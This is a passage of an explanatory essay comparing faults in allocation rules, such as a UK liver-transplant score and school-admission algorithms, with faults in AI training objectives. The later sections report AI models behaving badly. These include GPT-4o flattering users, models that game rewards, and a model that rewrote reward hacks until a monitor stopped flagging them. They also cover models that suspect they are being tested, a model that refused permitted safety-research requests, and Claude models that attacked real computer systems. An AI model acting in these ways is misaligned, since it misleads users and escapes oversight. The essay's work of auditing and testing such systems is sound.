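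A better argument for ranking by need is that giving each liver to whoever gains most from it can save fewer people than giving it to whoever can't wait. Suppose a second liver becomes available two years after the first. Zoe would live long enough to receive it, but Margaret would die within a year without a transplant, so both women get livers only if Margaret gets the first. This works only if Zoe's turn comes, and patients like Margaret, who would rank ahead of her, keep joining the list. One patient quoted in the 2025 statement by patient organisations had waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second.

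American evidence also suggests that ranking by need rather than benefit sacrifices little. *Liver Transplants*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, describes simulations by David Goldberg, who had campaigned to replace the American system of treating the sickest first. He found that ranking by benefit would barely improve survival after transplants and might reduce the number of transplants.

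### A bug by one of its two aims

NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* states that the scheme should increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the list. The five-year limit is compatible with the second aim but works against the first whenever it puts Margaret ahead of Zoe. Judged by the first aim, the limit is a bug in the rule, since the software calculated what the rule required.

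The developers gave the lack of data as their reason for the limit, but it could also be defended on ethical grounds. It counts saving a 65-year-old as worth about as much as saving a 30-year-old, and many people would prefer that to a system in which the young always come first. However, this principle does not explain why older patients should go ahead of younger ones with equally severe disease. That is justified only if the older patients really would die sooner without a transplant, and M1's estimates of this rely on limited records.

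The score's treatment of cancer patients is a clearer case of a specification bug. No documented aim required giving these patients so few livers, and the agency changed the score after investigating.

### What the agency has decided

NHS Blood and Transplant began a full review of the scheme and presented draft recommendations to patients in September 2025. *NLOS*, a response by the charity PSC Support, describes the main ones, which are to move to a need-based score that includes quality of life, stop using age as an unadjusted variable, give patients a way to appeal, and provide a score calculator. The charity, which represents people with a liver disease typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, supported all of these changes. It was alarmed to read in the draft that the agency had left agreed adjustments unimplemented for more than five years.

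A score based on need would remove the conflict by changing the aim, as Boston did when it dropped walk-zone priority. The agency would no longer promise the most years of life, so it would not have to predict survival decades after a transplant. But the result for younger patients would depend on how the score measured need, and if it kept M1's predictions unchanged, Margaret would still come first.

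The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe had co-written the *Lancet* letter and the Edinburgh study. On 2 December 2026 the agency announced that children would get higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). For livers, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the basis for ranking patients.

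## Experiments and theorems on who can detect an error

Sarah Meredith saw how the liver score worked once she had a calculator to test it with. Economists have studied what people need in order to notice errors in a centralized allocation. A description of the rule is often not enough. In an American survey experiment, few choices between two reserve rules showed a correct understanding of them. Publishing one number per school helps more, because applicants can use it to catch many errors on their own. Other errors can stay hidden unless all the applicants pool their information, so in practice only someone with the full data or the code can find them.

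### Choosing between two reserves

Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, who also studied the H-1B visa rules, ran the survey experiment for *Reversing Reserves* in December 2019 and January 2020. They asked 1,013 members of a national survey panel to imagine applying for a work visa or a place at an elite high school. In the school version, a lottery ranks 100 Blue and 100 Green students competing for 100 seats. The participant is Blue, and the school reserves some seats for Blue students. Each participant chose six times between a policy that fills the reserved seats first and one that fills them last, with different numbers of reserved seats. They then simulated one of the six choices and paid the participant $5 if it led to admission.

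One possible choice was between reserving the first 45 seats and reserving the last 40. If the last 40 are reserved, the school fills the 60 open seats first, and Blue students win about half of them. The reserved seats bring their total to about 70. If the first 45 are reserved, almost all of those seats go to Blue students who would have got in anyway, so their total stays at about 50. A Blue student's chance of admission is therefore 70 percent with 40 reserved seats and 50 percent with 45. The school would have to reserve the first 70 seats to admit as many Blue students as it does by reserving the last 40.

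The researchers varied the numbers to see when people switched from one policy to the other. In this example, someone who ignores the order prefers the reserved-first policy once it has more than 40 reserved seats, while someone who understands the order prefers it only above 70. Across all the choices, support for the reserved-first policy jumped by 40 percentage points where the numbers of seats were equal, but by only 3 points where the policies were equally good. The researchers conclude that about 40 percent of decisions treated the order as irrelevant and about 3 percent followed the correct rule. The other decisions fit neither pattern. Some participants may have known that the order matters but underestimated its effect, though the data suggest that at most a fifth of participants did.

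People with more education and higher cognitive test scores were more likely to ignore the order. Those who ignored it had at least understood that more reserved seats are better, which helps explain the result.

Every question stated which seats came first, an advantage the participants had over Boston's school committee. If people overlook the order even when it is stated, a committee whose papers never mention it is unlikely to ask about it. Parents are unlikely to correct the committee if they share its mistake. Experts can overlook the order too. *Reversing Reserves* gives the example of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which in October 2020 proposed a 10 percent reserve of Covid-19 vaccine for disadvantaged communities but didn't describe in their report how to process it.

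The survey is weaker evidence about what officials know. Participants averaged eight minutes on it and had a few dollars at stake, whereas officials can spend months on a policy and ask their staff to simulate it. The result for educated people makes it less likely that officials avoid the same mistakes, but the study didn't test officials as a group.

A survey also can't show whether a particular official made a mistake or exploited other people's mistakes. *Reversing Reserves* describes an organiser who wants credit for helping a group without actually helping it. Reserving the first 30 percent of seats sounds more generous than reserving the last 5 percent, but it may have no effect.

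### One applicant and a list of cutoffs

An applicant can check her own result without knowing anyone else's list if the authority publishes each school's cutoff, the lowest score among the students it admitted. In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan (2025) distinguish doubt about whether the authority worked out her place correctly from doubt about whether it used the promised procedure at all. They show that cutoffs are enough to resolve the first doubt.

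Suppose a town uses deferred acceptance and assigns Tara to Station school, where she gets ten extra points because her brother is a pupil.

| Tara's list | Her score | Published cutoff | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 71 | 78 | No |
| Hilltop | 71 | 69 | Yes |
| Station | 81 | 55 | Yes |

Tara should get the first school on her list whose cutoff she meets, which is Hilltop. Hilltop admitted someone with 69 points and rejected her with 71, so the assignment is wrong. In the invented town with North, South and East, Ben could have detected an error with the same check when the program dropped the first line of his list, because he met North's cutoff.

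The check works only if Tara's scores are right. In 2020 Boston wrongly rejected dozens of students from its most prestigious exam schools. *Transparent matching mechanisms* (Möller, 2026) reports that a tutor discovered the problem when a student's grades didn't match the official admissions score. Comparing the official score with a cutoff would probably not have revealed the error. A similar error occurred in 2023, despite an external audit.

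The town could also announce a false cutoff. If it announced 72 for Hilltop, Tara would think she had missed a place by one point. The pupil who got in with 69 could tell it was wrong, but she would have little reason to mention it.

Schools with reserved seats need a cutoff for each type of seat. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* studies when a student can confirm both her school and her type of seat from her own score and the published cutoffs. Essentially only two versions of deferred acceptance make this possible while also being strategy-proof and never forcing an unacceptable school on anyone. In the version the paper highlights, a student gets a reserved seat only if she can't win an open one. Suppose the open cutoff is 80 and the reserved cutoff is 65. A student from the reserved group with 83 points should get an open seat, and one with 70 should get a reserved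 seat. If the student with 83 is given a reserved seat, she can tell that the school made an error, because she didn't need that seat.

Publishing both cutoffs might have exposed Boston's fault without any theory, because children inside and outside the walk zone would often have needed about the same lottery number.

When several quotas apply to the same places, more than one allocation may satisfy the rules, and the thresholds depend partly on which one the authority picks. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) gives a method for finding an allocation in which the lowest-ranked person admitted ranks as high as possible.

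Hakimov and Raghavan also tested their remedies in a laboratory experiment and found strong support for them. This is good evidence that people can use this kind of information once they have it, but such an experiment can't easily measure how many families would look up a cutoff after receiving an offer.

### When everyone's check passes

Some errors leave every applicant with a result that agrees with the cutoffs. Suppose three applicants compete for three schools with one place each.

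| Applicant | Preferences, best first | Score at Park | Score at Mill | Score at Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Park, Mill, Lake | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Petra | Mill, Park, Lake | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Quinn | Lake, Park, Mill | 70 | 70 | 90 |

The town has announced deferred acceptance with the applicants proposing, which would give all three their first choice. By mistake, the program lets the schools propose. Park makes an offer to Petra, Mill to Omar and Lake to Quinn, and the procedure stops. Omar and Petra have each lost their first choice.

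All three published cutoffs are now 90. Omar scored 50 at Park and 90 at Mill, so Mill looks like the right result for him. Petra's check passes in the same way. So cutoffs would not have revealed that the residency match favoured hospitals.

Möller proves that this example reflects a general rule. In the basic model, applicants know everyone's scores and final places but only their own preferences. An authority that has announced deferred acceptance can use a different procedure without any individual applicant detecting it if and only if that procedure still produces stable matches. The result also holds when applicants know only the number of places, the cutoffs, and their own scores and assignment. Announcing deferred acceptance therefore commits an authority to a stable match, but not to the one best for applicants.

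This gap may matter little in a large market. In the basic model, if an applicant gets the same place whichever side proposes, she gets that place in every stable match, so a hidden switch between stable matches can't affect her. Nearly all applicants in the residency match would have gotten the same place whichever side proposed.

In 2005, Boston considered another procedure, top trading cycles, which lets applicants trade their priorities with one another. The city's committee preferred deferred acceptance and said that trading behind the scenes would make assignments less transparent. Möller's results support this concern. Suppose Rosa has the highest priority at Park but wants Mill, and Sven has the highest priority at Mill but wants Park. The procedure should let them swap. If the program skips the trade, Rosa gets Park and Sven gets Mill. Each can assume that the other preferred the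 school they got, so neither can tell that the program made an error.

Hakimov and Raghavan combine cutoffs with a process that asks applicants for one school at a time, so that a switch to another procedure can be detected. In the town with three applicants, Omar first names Park, Petra names Mill and Quinn names Lake. To move Omar to Mill, the authority would have to reject him at Park and publish a cutoff there above 50, as if Petra or Quinn had applied. If one of them had, Mill or Lake would have no applicant. If the authority reports that one of those schools is empty, the person who just applied there knows the report is false. If it reports that both are full, it has accounted for four applicants in a town with three.

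Hakimov writes in a seminar abstract that this combination prevents even a corrupt designer who gives students false information from making undetected changes. But families have to respond in several rounds instead of submitting one list.

### How many people it takes to prove an error

Applicants can learn more by comparing their results, and Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, calculate how many of them may need to do so. A group can prove an error if the announced rule could not have given its members their places, whatever lists and scores everyone else had. Each possible error has a smallest group that can prove it, and a procedure's "auditability index" is the largest of these group sizes. Their shorter paper gives results for four procedures.

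| Procedure | Applicants needed for the hardest error |
|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a fixed order | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance | 2 |
| Deferred acceptance | All |
| Top trading cycles | All |

Omar and Petra's case shows why deferred acceptance is hard to check. They compare results and find that each has the other's first choice. Quinn's list could explain this, even though it looks like proof of an error. If Quinn had put Park first and Lake second, she would have taken Park from Omar. He would then have taken Mill from Petra, and Petra would have taken Park from Quinn. Quinn would have ended up at Lake, and all three would have the places they have now. Only Quinn can rule this out, by revealing that she put Lake first. In a larger town, any of the other applicants could have started such a chain, so all of them would have to reveal their lists.

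If the town had announced immediate acceptance, Omar and Petra could have proved the error by themselves. Omar ranked Park first and Petra ranked it second. Under immediate acceptance, Park considers everyone who ranked it first before anyone who ranked it second, so Quinn's list makes no difference.

But immediate acceptance gives families a reason to misreport their preferences. Möller shows that this trade-off is hard to avoid. The result covers procedures that are strategy-proof and always produce either a stable match or one that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. Under these procedures, a single applicant can detect every departure only if the procedure is a dictatorship, in which applicants choose one after another. That may suit a system in which one exam score decides everything, but not a city where a child has high priority at her brother's school and low priority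 elsewhere.

The index describes the worst case, and many errors in deferred acceptance are much easier to prove. If the result isn't stable, two people are enough to prove the error when one wanted a place that the other holds with a lower priority. Elsa and Nils are such a pair in the invented Gothenburg example, and their addresses would have proved to a court that the program hadn't ranked children by walking distance.

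Elsa would have had trouble getting this proof. She didn't know who had taken her place, and Nils had reason not to help because he would have lost a school he wanted. Grigoryan and Möller measure how much information a group needs, assuming that its members know the rule and report their lists and scores truthfully. Their index doesn't predict whether these people will meet or cooperate. Möller also leaves out cases in which someone bribes applicants to conceal a departure.

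An auditor who can demand files doesn't need Nils's cooperation, but a sample may miss his file. A random 10 percent of files has only about a 1 percent chance of containing both members of a particular pair, and a random half has a 25 percent chance. For the hardest errors in deferred acceptance, even 99 percent of the files would not be enough. A sample is more likely to contain at least one complete pair if a program has made the same mistake many times.

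Auditors can also find errors that are visible in a single file. Chicago's school inspectors checked more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. According to the inspectors' report, which Grigoryan and Möller quote, many principals didn't know all the rules, which were scattered across several documents or websites, and others knowingly broke them. Some failures may have been paperwork errors, so the number of children wrongly admitted was probably lower.

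### What a proof covers

A proof can rule out certain errors before anyone applies. Nipkow's machine-checked proof for deferred acceptance, for instance, covers every possible set of preference lists in the textbook problem, while a test covers only the lists the tester tries.

One way to build such a proof is to find a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. When each school has one place, Gale and Shapley's argument for stability uses the condition that any school that has rejected someone holds an applicant with higher priority. The developer also has to prove that the program stops. It does, because no applicant applies to the same school twice. With three applicants and three schools, there can be at most nine applications.

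If a programmer forgets to let schools replace an applicant they already hold, the program still runs normally and gets many cases right. But the proof fails where a school rejects someone with higher priority than the applicant it holds, because the condition is false there. An ordinary test would reveal the mistake only if it included such a case.

A proof of stability would not reveal the error in Omar and Petra's town, because the version in which schools propose is stable too. Nipkow's theorem about the best match for the proposing side would help, but only if the town checked that applicants do the proposing in its program.

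The theorem also takes the rankings as given. In a real school system, other code calculates them from grades, addresses and lottery numbers. A mistake in that code would lead to wrong placements even if the matching program had been proved correct.

### Three tests on one faulty program

A property test can check the whole system, including the code that calculates the rankings, and the tester doesn't need to read any of the code. Suppose a selective school has 100 places and 400 applicants, 160 of them from low-income families. The rule ranks applicants by their average score in maths and reading, each out of 100, and uses a lottery to break ties. It fills 70 open places first and then 30 places reserved for low-income pupils. The school's new program contains several mistakes.

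A better score should never lead to a worse result. To test this, someone raises one applicant's maths score a point at a time and reruns the program. With 99 points she gets a place, but with 100 she loses it, because the program keeps only the last two digits and reads her score as zero. Raising her score from 60 to 70 would not have exposed the error, so the test needs to include extreme scores.

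To check that equal applicants have equal chances, as they should, the tester enters two identical applicants competing for the last place and runs the lottery repeatedly. The program draws a number from 1 to 100 for each applicant and breaks ties by picking whoever comes first in the file. Ties happen in one run out of 100, so the applicant who comes first wins 50.5 percent of the time. In 1,000 runs she would win about 505 times instead of 500, but chance alone often moves the count by 16 or more. The tester would need about 90,000 runs for the difference to stand out clearly. The fault in the US visa lottery was so large that a single run would have exposed it.

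If a policy is meant to have an effect, changing its setting should change the outcome. The tester sets the reserve to zero and reruns the program on the same applicants. If both groups have similar scores, low-income pupils get about 40 places without a reserve. With it, they should get about 58, 28 open and 30 reserved. The program gives them 40 both times because it fills the reserved places first. This test is especially useful for the misunderstanding in *Reversing Reserves*, since the tester can find the fault without knowing that the order matters.

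However, the tester has to use the school's real setting of 30 reserved places. If she reserves 50, the program admits 50 low-income pupils rather than 40, so the outcome changes and the test passes, even though the correct number is 70. An unchanged outcome doesn't always indicate a bug, either. If the school had wanted to guarantee low-income pupils at least 30 places, 40 would be correct.

### A condition nobody wrote down

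The program also ranks applicants by their maths score alone and ignores reading, a fault that none of these tests would catch. A higher reading score has no effect, so it never leads to a worse result. Two identical applicants still have the same chances apart from the lottery fault, and correcting the order of the seats would still make the reserve work. Even a program that ignored both scores and drew names at random could pass the test for better scores if it used the same random numbers each time.

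To catch this fault, testers must also check that a better reading score sometimes wins an applicant a place. This is easy to test once someone has thought of it.

A proof has the same limitation. A developer could prove that the program ranks applicants correctly by score, but if the specification defines the score as the maths mark, the proof is valid and the school still admits the wrong pupils. Boston could have proved that its program set aside half of each school's seats for neighbours. To discover the fault, someone would have had to add to the specification that neighbours should do substantially better than with no priority, which most people probably took for granted.

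People affected by the results may think of conditions that developers overlook, as the patient group did when it objected to the liver score's five-year limit. The developers could have turned that objection into a test before launch.

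## AI training objectives: incident reports and audits

Developers of AI models also write specifications, and two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published accounts of cases in which theirs rewarded the wrong thing. In a training stage called reinforcement learning, a language model (a program that generates text) writes many answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is the training objective, and it usually has several parts. A second model, the reward model, is trained on human raters' comparisons of answers to predict which ones people would prefer. Automatic graders check what a program can test, such as whether code runs. Penalties lower the score for side effects such as unnatural language. Each part only approximates what the developers want. For example,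 raters may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and a grader may test only half the task. Somebody also has to decide how much each part counts.

### A reversed sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built an early system of this kind at OpenAI. Raters saw four possible continuations of a text and picked the best. The reward model gave each continuation a score, and the researchers adjusted it so that the scores predicted the raters' choices. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, amount to a 61 percent chance that a rater picks the first. The researchers then trained a language model to increase this quantity:

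reward = score − β × log(π ÷ ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training would write the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model would write it. The last term penalizes drift from the original model, which was trained on books and web pages, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a text that has become eight times as likely loses about 0.2 points. Without the penalty, the model could have scored highly with incoherent text.

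One aim was to produce text with a positive tone. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would have turned the penalty for unnatural language into a bonus and produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out and the penalty still worked as intended.

| Text | Score | Penalty | Intended reward | Whole reward reversed | Reward with the actual bug |
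|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and natural | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Nasty and natural | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 6 | −7 | 7 | −5 |

The bug therefore rewarded fluent text that raters would hate. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The training program ran normally because it can increase a reversed reward as easily as a correct one. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord. Comparing the finished reward code's scores for one pleasant and one nasty sentence before training would also have helped.

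The same team trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and the objective went wrong without any coding error. Raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. This worried the researchers, who compared the summaries with the originals and found that the model was copying whole sentences 71 percent of the time for posts and 98 percent of the time for articles. Raters preferred the first three sentences of the original to the model's summaries.

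The researchers had told raters to mark down inaccuracy and repetition but hadn't mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Some raters probably also looked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was true. As with the liver score, the fault was in the target variable, here the approval of people working fast. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have corrected it. The researchers also had no firm standard of their own to check against, since they agreed with one another on the best of four texts only about 60 percent of the time.

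### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". This behavior contradicted the company's published rules for its models, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

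The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Its account doesn't give the actual weights, but hypothetical scores for two replies to the same question show how the added signal can change which reply scores higher.

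| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 8 | 5 |
| Thumbs-up signal | 5 | 9 |
| Total if the primary signal counts for 80 percent | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Total if it counts for 50 percent | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The flattering reply wins when the primary signal has a weight below 57 percent. In Portugal's teacher ranking, a mistake in the weights put some candidates in the wrong order. In AI training, such a mistake can put replies in the wrong order and also change how the model answers in general, because training makes the winning kind of reply more common.

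Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company released the update despite the experts' unease because the evaluation and A/B test results were good.

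The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because it measured usage, preferences between answers, and thumbs-up ratings, and the new training signal rewarded those same ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test because of the fault. Checking Gothenburg's eight-kilometre limit with the program's own straight-line distances would have had the same weakness.

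OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, and after two days of watching early usage and feedback, it was clear that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. OpenAI is the only source for what happened inside the company, though it did admit to overriding its own testers.

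### Rewarding goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a sillier fault with much better evidence about its cause. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. When staff looked into its verbal habits, a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52 percent. The increase didn't look especially alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

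ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI had trained it with a reward for a playful, nerdy style. When staff compared responses to the same tasks with and without creature words, the reward favoured those with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Nobody had intended this, and neither the company's tests nor its training statistics had revealed it. A property test could have caught it by replacing "goblin" with a more ordinary word and checking that the reward hardly changed.

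OpenAI gave this reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but its mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for later training, which can reinforce a habit. OpenAI retired the nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tested it immediately noticed the goblins. The company had to add an instruction to suppress them.

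### Graders that could see the reasoning

Models such as Anthropic's Claude write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs of cheating or deception, which works only if training hasn't rewarded the reasoning for looking good. If a model writes that it will skip the hard part of a task and a grader lowers the reward because of it, training may stop the model from skipping the hard part, or only from writing that it will. Anthropic says it therefore keeps the reasoning out of the reward, apart from some filtering of example data.

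In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error was confined to office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and maths problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Before training, Anthropic had checked its tasks for rewards that a model could exploit and for instructions that didn't match the reward. These checks found numerous problems, but the company hadn't measured how many they missed.

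Users could not have discovered the error because the graders run only inside the company. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller leak in Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the graders would probably have revealed the larger leak. A sample of that size would miss a leak in 8 percent of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries.

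In August 2026 Anthropic published estimates for more models, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The table's last column shows the chance that a random sample of 100 episodes would contain at least one leak.

| Model | Episodes with a leak | Chance of finding one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
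| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because it covers only episodes that Anthropic later used for training. Redwood thought a few hours' work should have been enough to notice the leak in Opus 4.6. A sample of 100 would have missed it four times out of five, based on the August figures. Sampling each type of task separately would make the leak more likely to be found, because the leaks were concentrated in a few types.

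A better method, which Redwood also suggests, is to change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and recalculate the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the grader has access to reasoning that it shouldn't. Developers could run this test on every task before training.

The extent of the damage from the leaks is less clear. In April Anthropic thought it plausible that the leaks had affected the model's ability to keep its reasoning hidden. By August, according to Mowshowitz, the company believed the leaks had substantially reduced what monitors could learn from Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. It also admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were fixed, but then found more.

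### Learning the offence along with the confession

The August report describes another training error, which Anthropic corrected before release. Its staff had built a set of example conversations in which the model has already misbehaved and then reports what it did. They wanted the model to learn only the reporting. When a model learns from examples, the training program reduces a quantity called the loss:

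loss = −(w₁ × log p₁ + w₂ × log p₂)

In a two-turn conversation with misbehaviour in the first turn and a confession in the second, the misbehaviour should have a training weight of 0 and the confession a weight of 1, so that training makes only the confession more likely. A bug gave every turn a weight of 1, so the model learned to misbehave as well as to confess.

The fault was in the weights, so reading the examples would not have revealed it, but it did show up in the model's behaviour. At this early stage, the model was about twice as likely to go along with harmful text already inserted in its answers as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point. It also scored worse on harmlessness and sycophancy. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from the point before it had used the examples. The final models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came from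 the restarted run. Ireland couldn't start again in this way because students already had their grades.

### Planting faults to test the auditors

When auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing, nobody knows whether they missed something. An auditing game avoids this problem because one group trains a hidden objective into a model, and an auditor who doesn't know what it is has to find it. Anthropic has released a summary of one game in which the auditor was an AI system. The auditor began with ordinary conversation and then spent 80 turns cataloguing unusual behaviour. It searched the model's training data for possible sources, tested other explanations and was still working through different fields of knowledge at turn 780. The data search took only five turns, but an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation to do it.

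One game isn't enough to estimate a success rate. It is also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditor knows there is something to find.

Anthropic tested the system that monitors its models during training for problems such as reward hacks, in which a model earns the reward without properly doing the task. The test used a set of realistic reward hacks and several datasets that earlier research had found to cause wider misbehaviour. The monitor reliably detected all the datasets. It also detected about 90 percent of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them as severe problems if they had appeared in training.

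Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite some of the detected hacks to make them less noticeable. All of them would still have counted as severe after one attempt at each, but about 40 percent would no longer have counted as severe after up to 50 attempts with feedback from the monitor. The company considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

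The 90 percent figure applies only to the kinds of hack that Anthropic thought to include. Similarly, the errors that Goutagny and colleagues planted in French benefits code were limited to the kinds they thought of.

Anthropic's researchers have also tried to create misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) and succeeded. But small changes to the company's normal training didn't readily produce a model with coherent or subtle bad aims, which is somewhat reassuring about accidental errors. The study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence in the result.

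### Why reading the objective isn't enough

An allocation rule always produces the same places from the same lists and lottery numbers, which is why Dur and colleagues could replay Boston's admissions. A training objective determines much less about the finished model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from a video game, in which a program earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right rather than look for the coin.

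The reward in that game was exactly what the developers intended, and the program earned it. Running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward in every training level, so developers can't tell from the reward code or the scores which of the two the program has learned. They have to move the coin to find out. That test is obvious in hindsight for a game with one coin, but a language model learns from such a wide range of texts and tasks that nobody can list all the features that happen to coincide with a high reward.

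Anthropic reports that one of its models was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. The cause was an imbalance between sets of training examples about safe behaviour, which led the model to refuse requests with certain stylistic features. Such faults are hard to find because each example can be harmless by itself. To confirm the cause, the company had to show that changing the style changed how often the model refused.

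Training can also greatly increase the effect of a small gap in the objective. Suppose a model uses a certain trick in one answer out of 1,000, and the grader wrongly gives it full marks. If each round of training doubles the odds that the model uses the trick, it will appear in about half of all answers after ten rounds. An allocation program applies a faulty rule the same way every year, although applicants may learn to exploit it. Training also searches through a very large number of outputs. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human comparisons for a task but generated two million texts in training, so the reward model scored most of them without a human judgment.

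People are also less likely to notice when they get a bad result from a model. A pupil rejected by her first-choice school knows that she lost something, even if she can't tell whether the decision was correct. Someone who asks a chatbot about a business plan and gets a flattering answer has no honest answer to compare it with.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

Escher and Banovic could audit Pennsylvania's benefits website with invented families because the site treated them exactly like real ones, but a language model may not treat test cases like real use. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview and found that in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioural tests, the model suspected a test without mentioning this in its reasoning. Suspicion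 doesn't prove that a model behaves differently, but it makes good test results weaker evidence about normal use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

In 2026 Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that in one incident Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When researchers edited the transcript to make this evidence more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic had seen no sign of this behavior in its audits before release, and it found no single cause in the training.

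Real use can also reveal behaviour that tests miss. In Mythos Preview's early stages, its most worrying behaviour appeared when Anthropic's staff used it for complex work. The company admitted that it hadn't known how risky the model was when it first gave them access.

Outside reviewers of these models have had less access to records than Geisel's inspectors had for the US visa lottery. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause it. They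 gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

### Can AI developers learn from allocation systems?

Several of the AI incidents resemble the allocation cases. A reversed sign is the same kind of error as Ireland's program choosing the two weakest subjects instead of the two best. The approval ratings for GPT-4o were as uninformative as the share of Boston pupils who got their first choice. People wrote the reward code, set the example weights and chose the signals, and they could have tested all three on a small case before training, as the contractor could have done with the visa lottery. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most leaks of reasoning would have taken about two weeks of one person's time.

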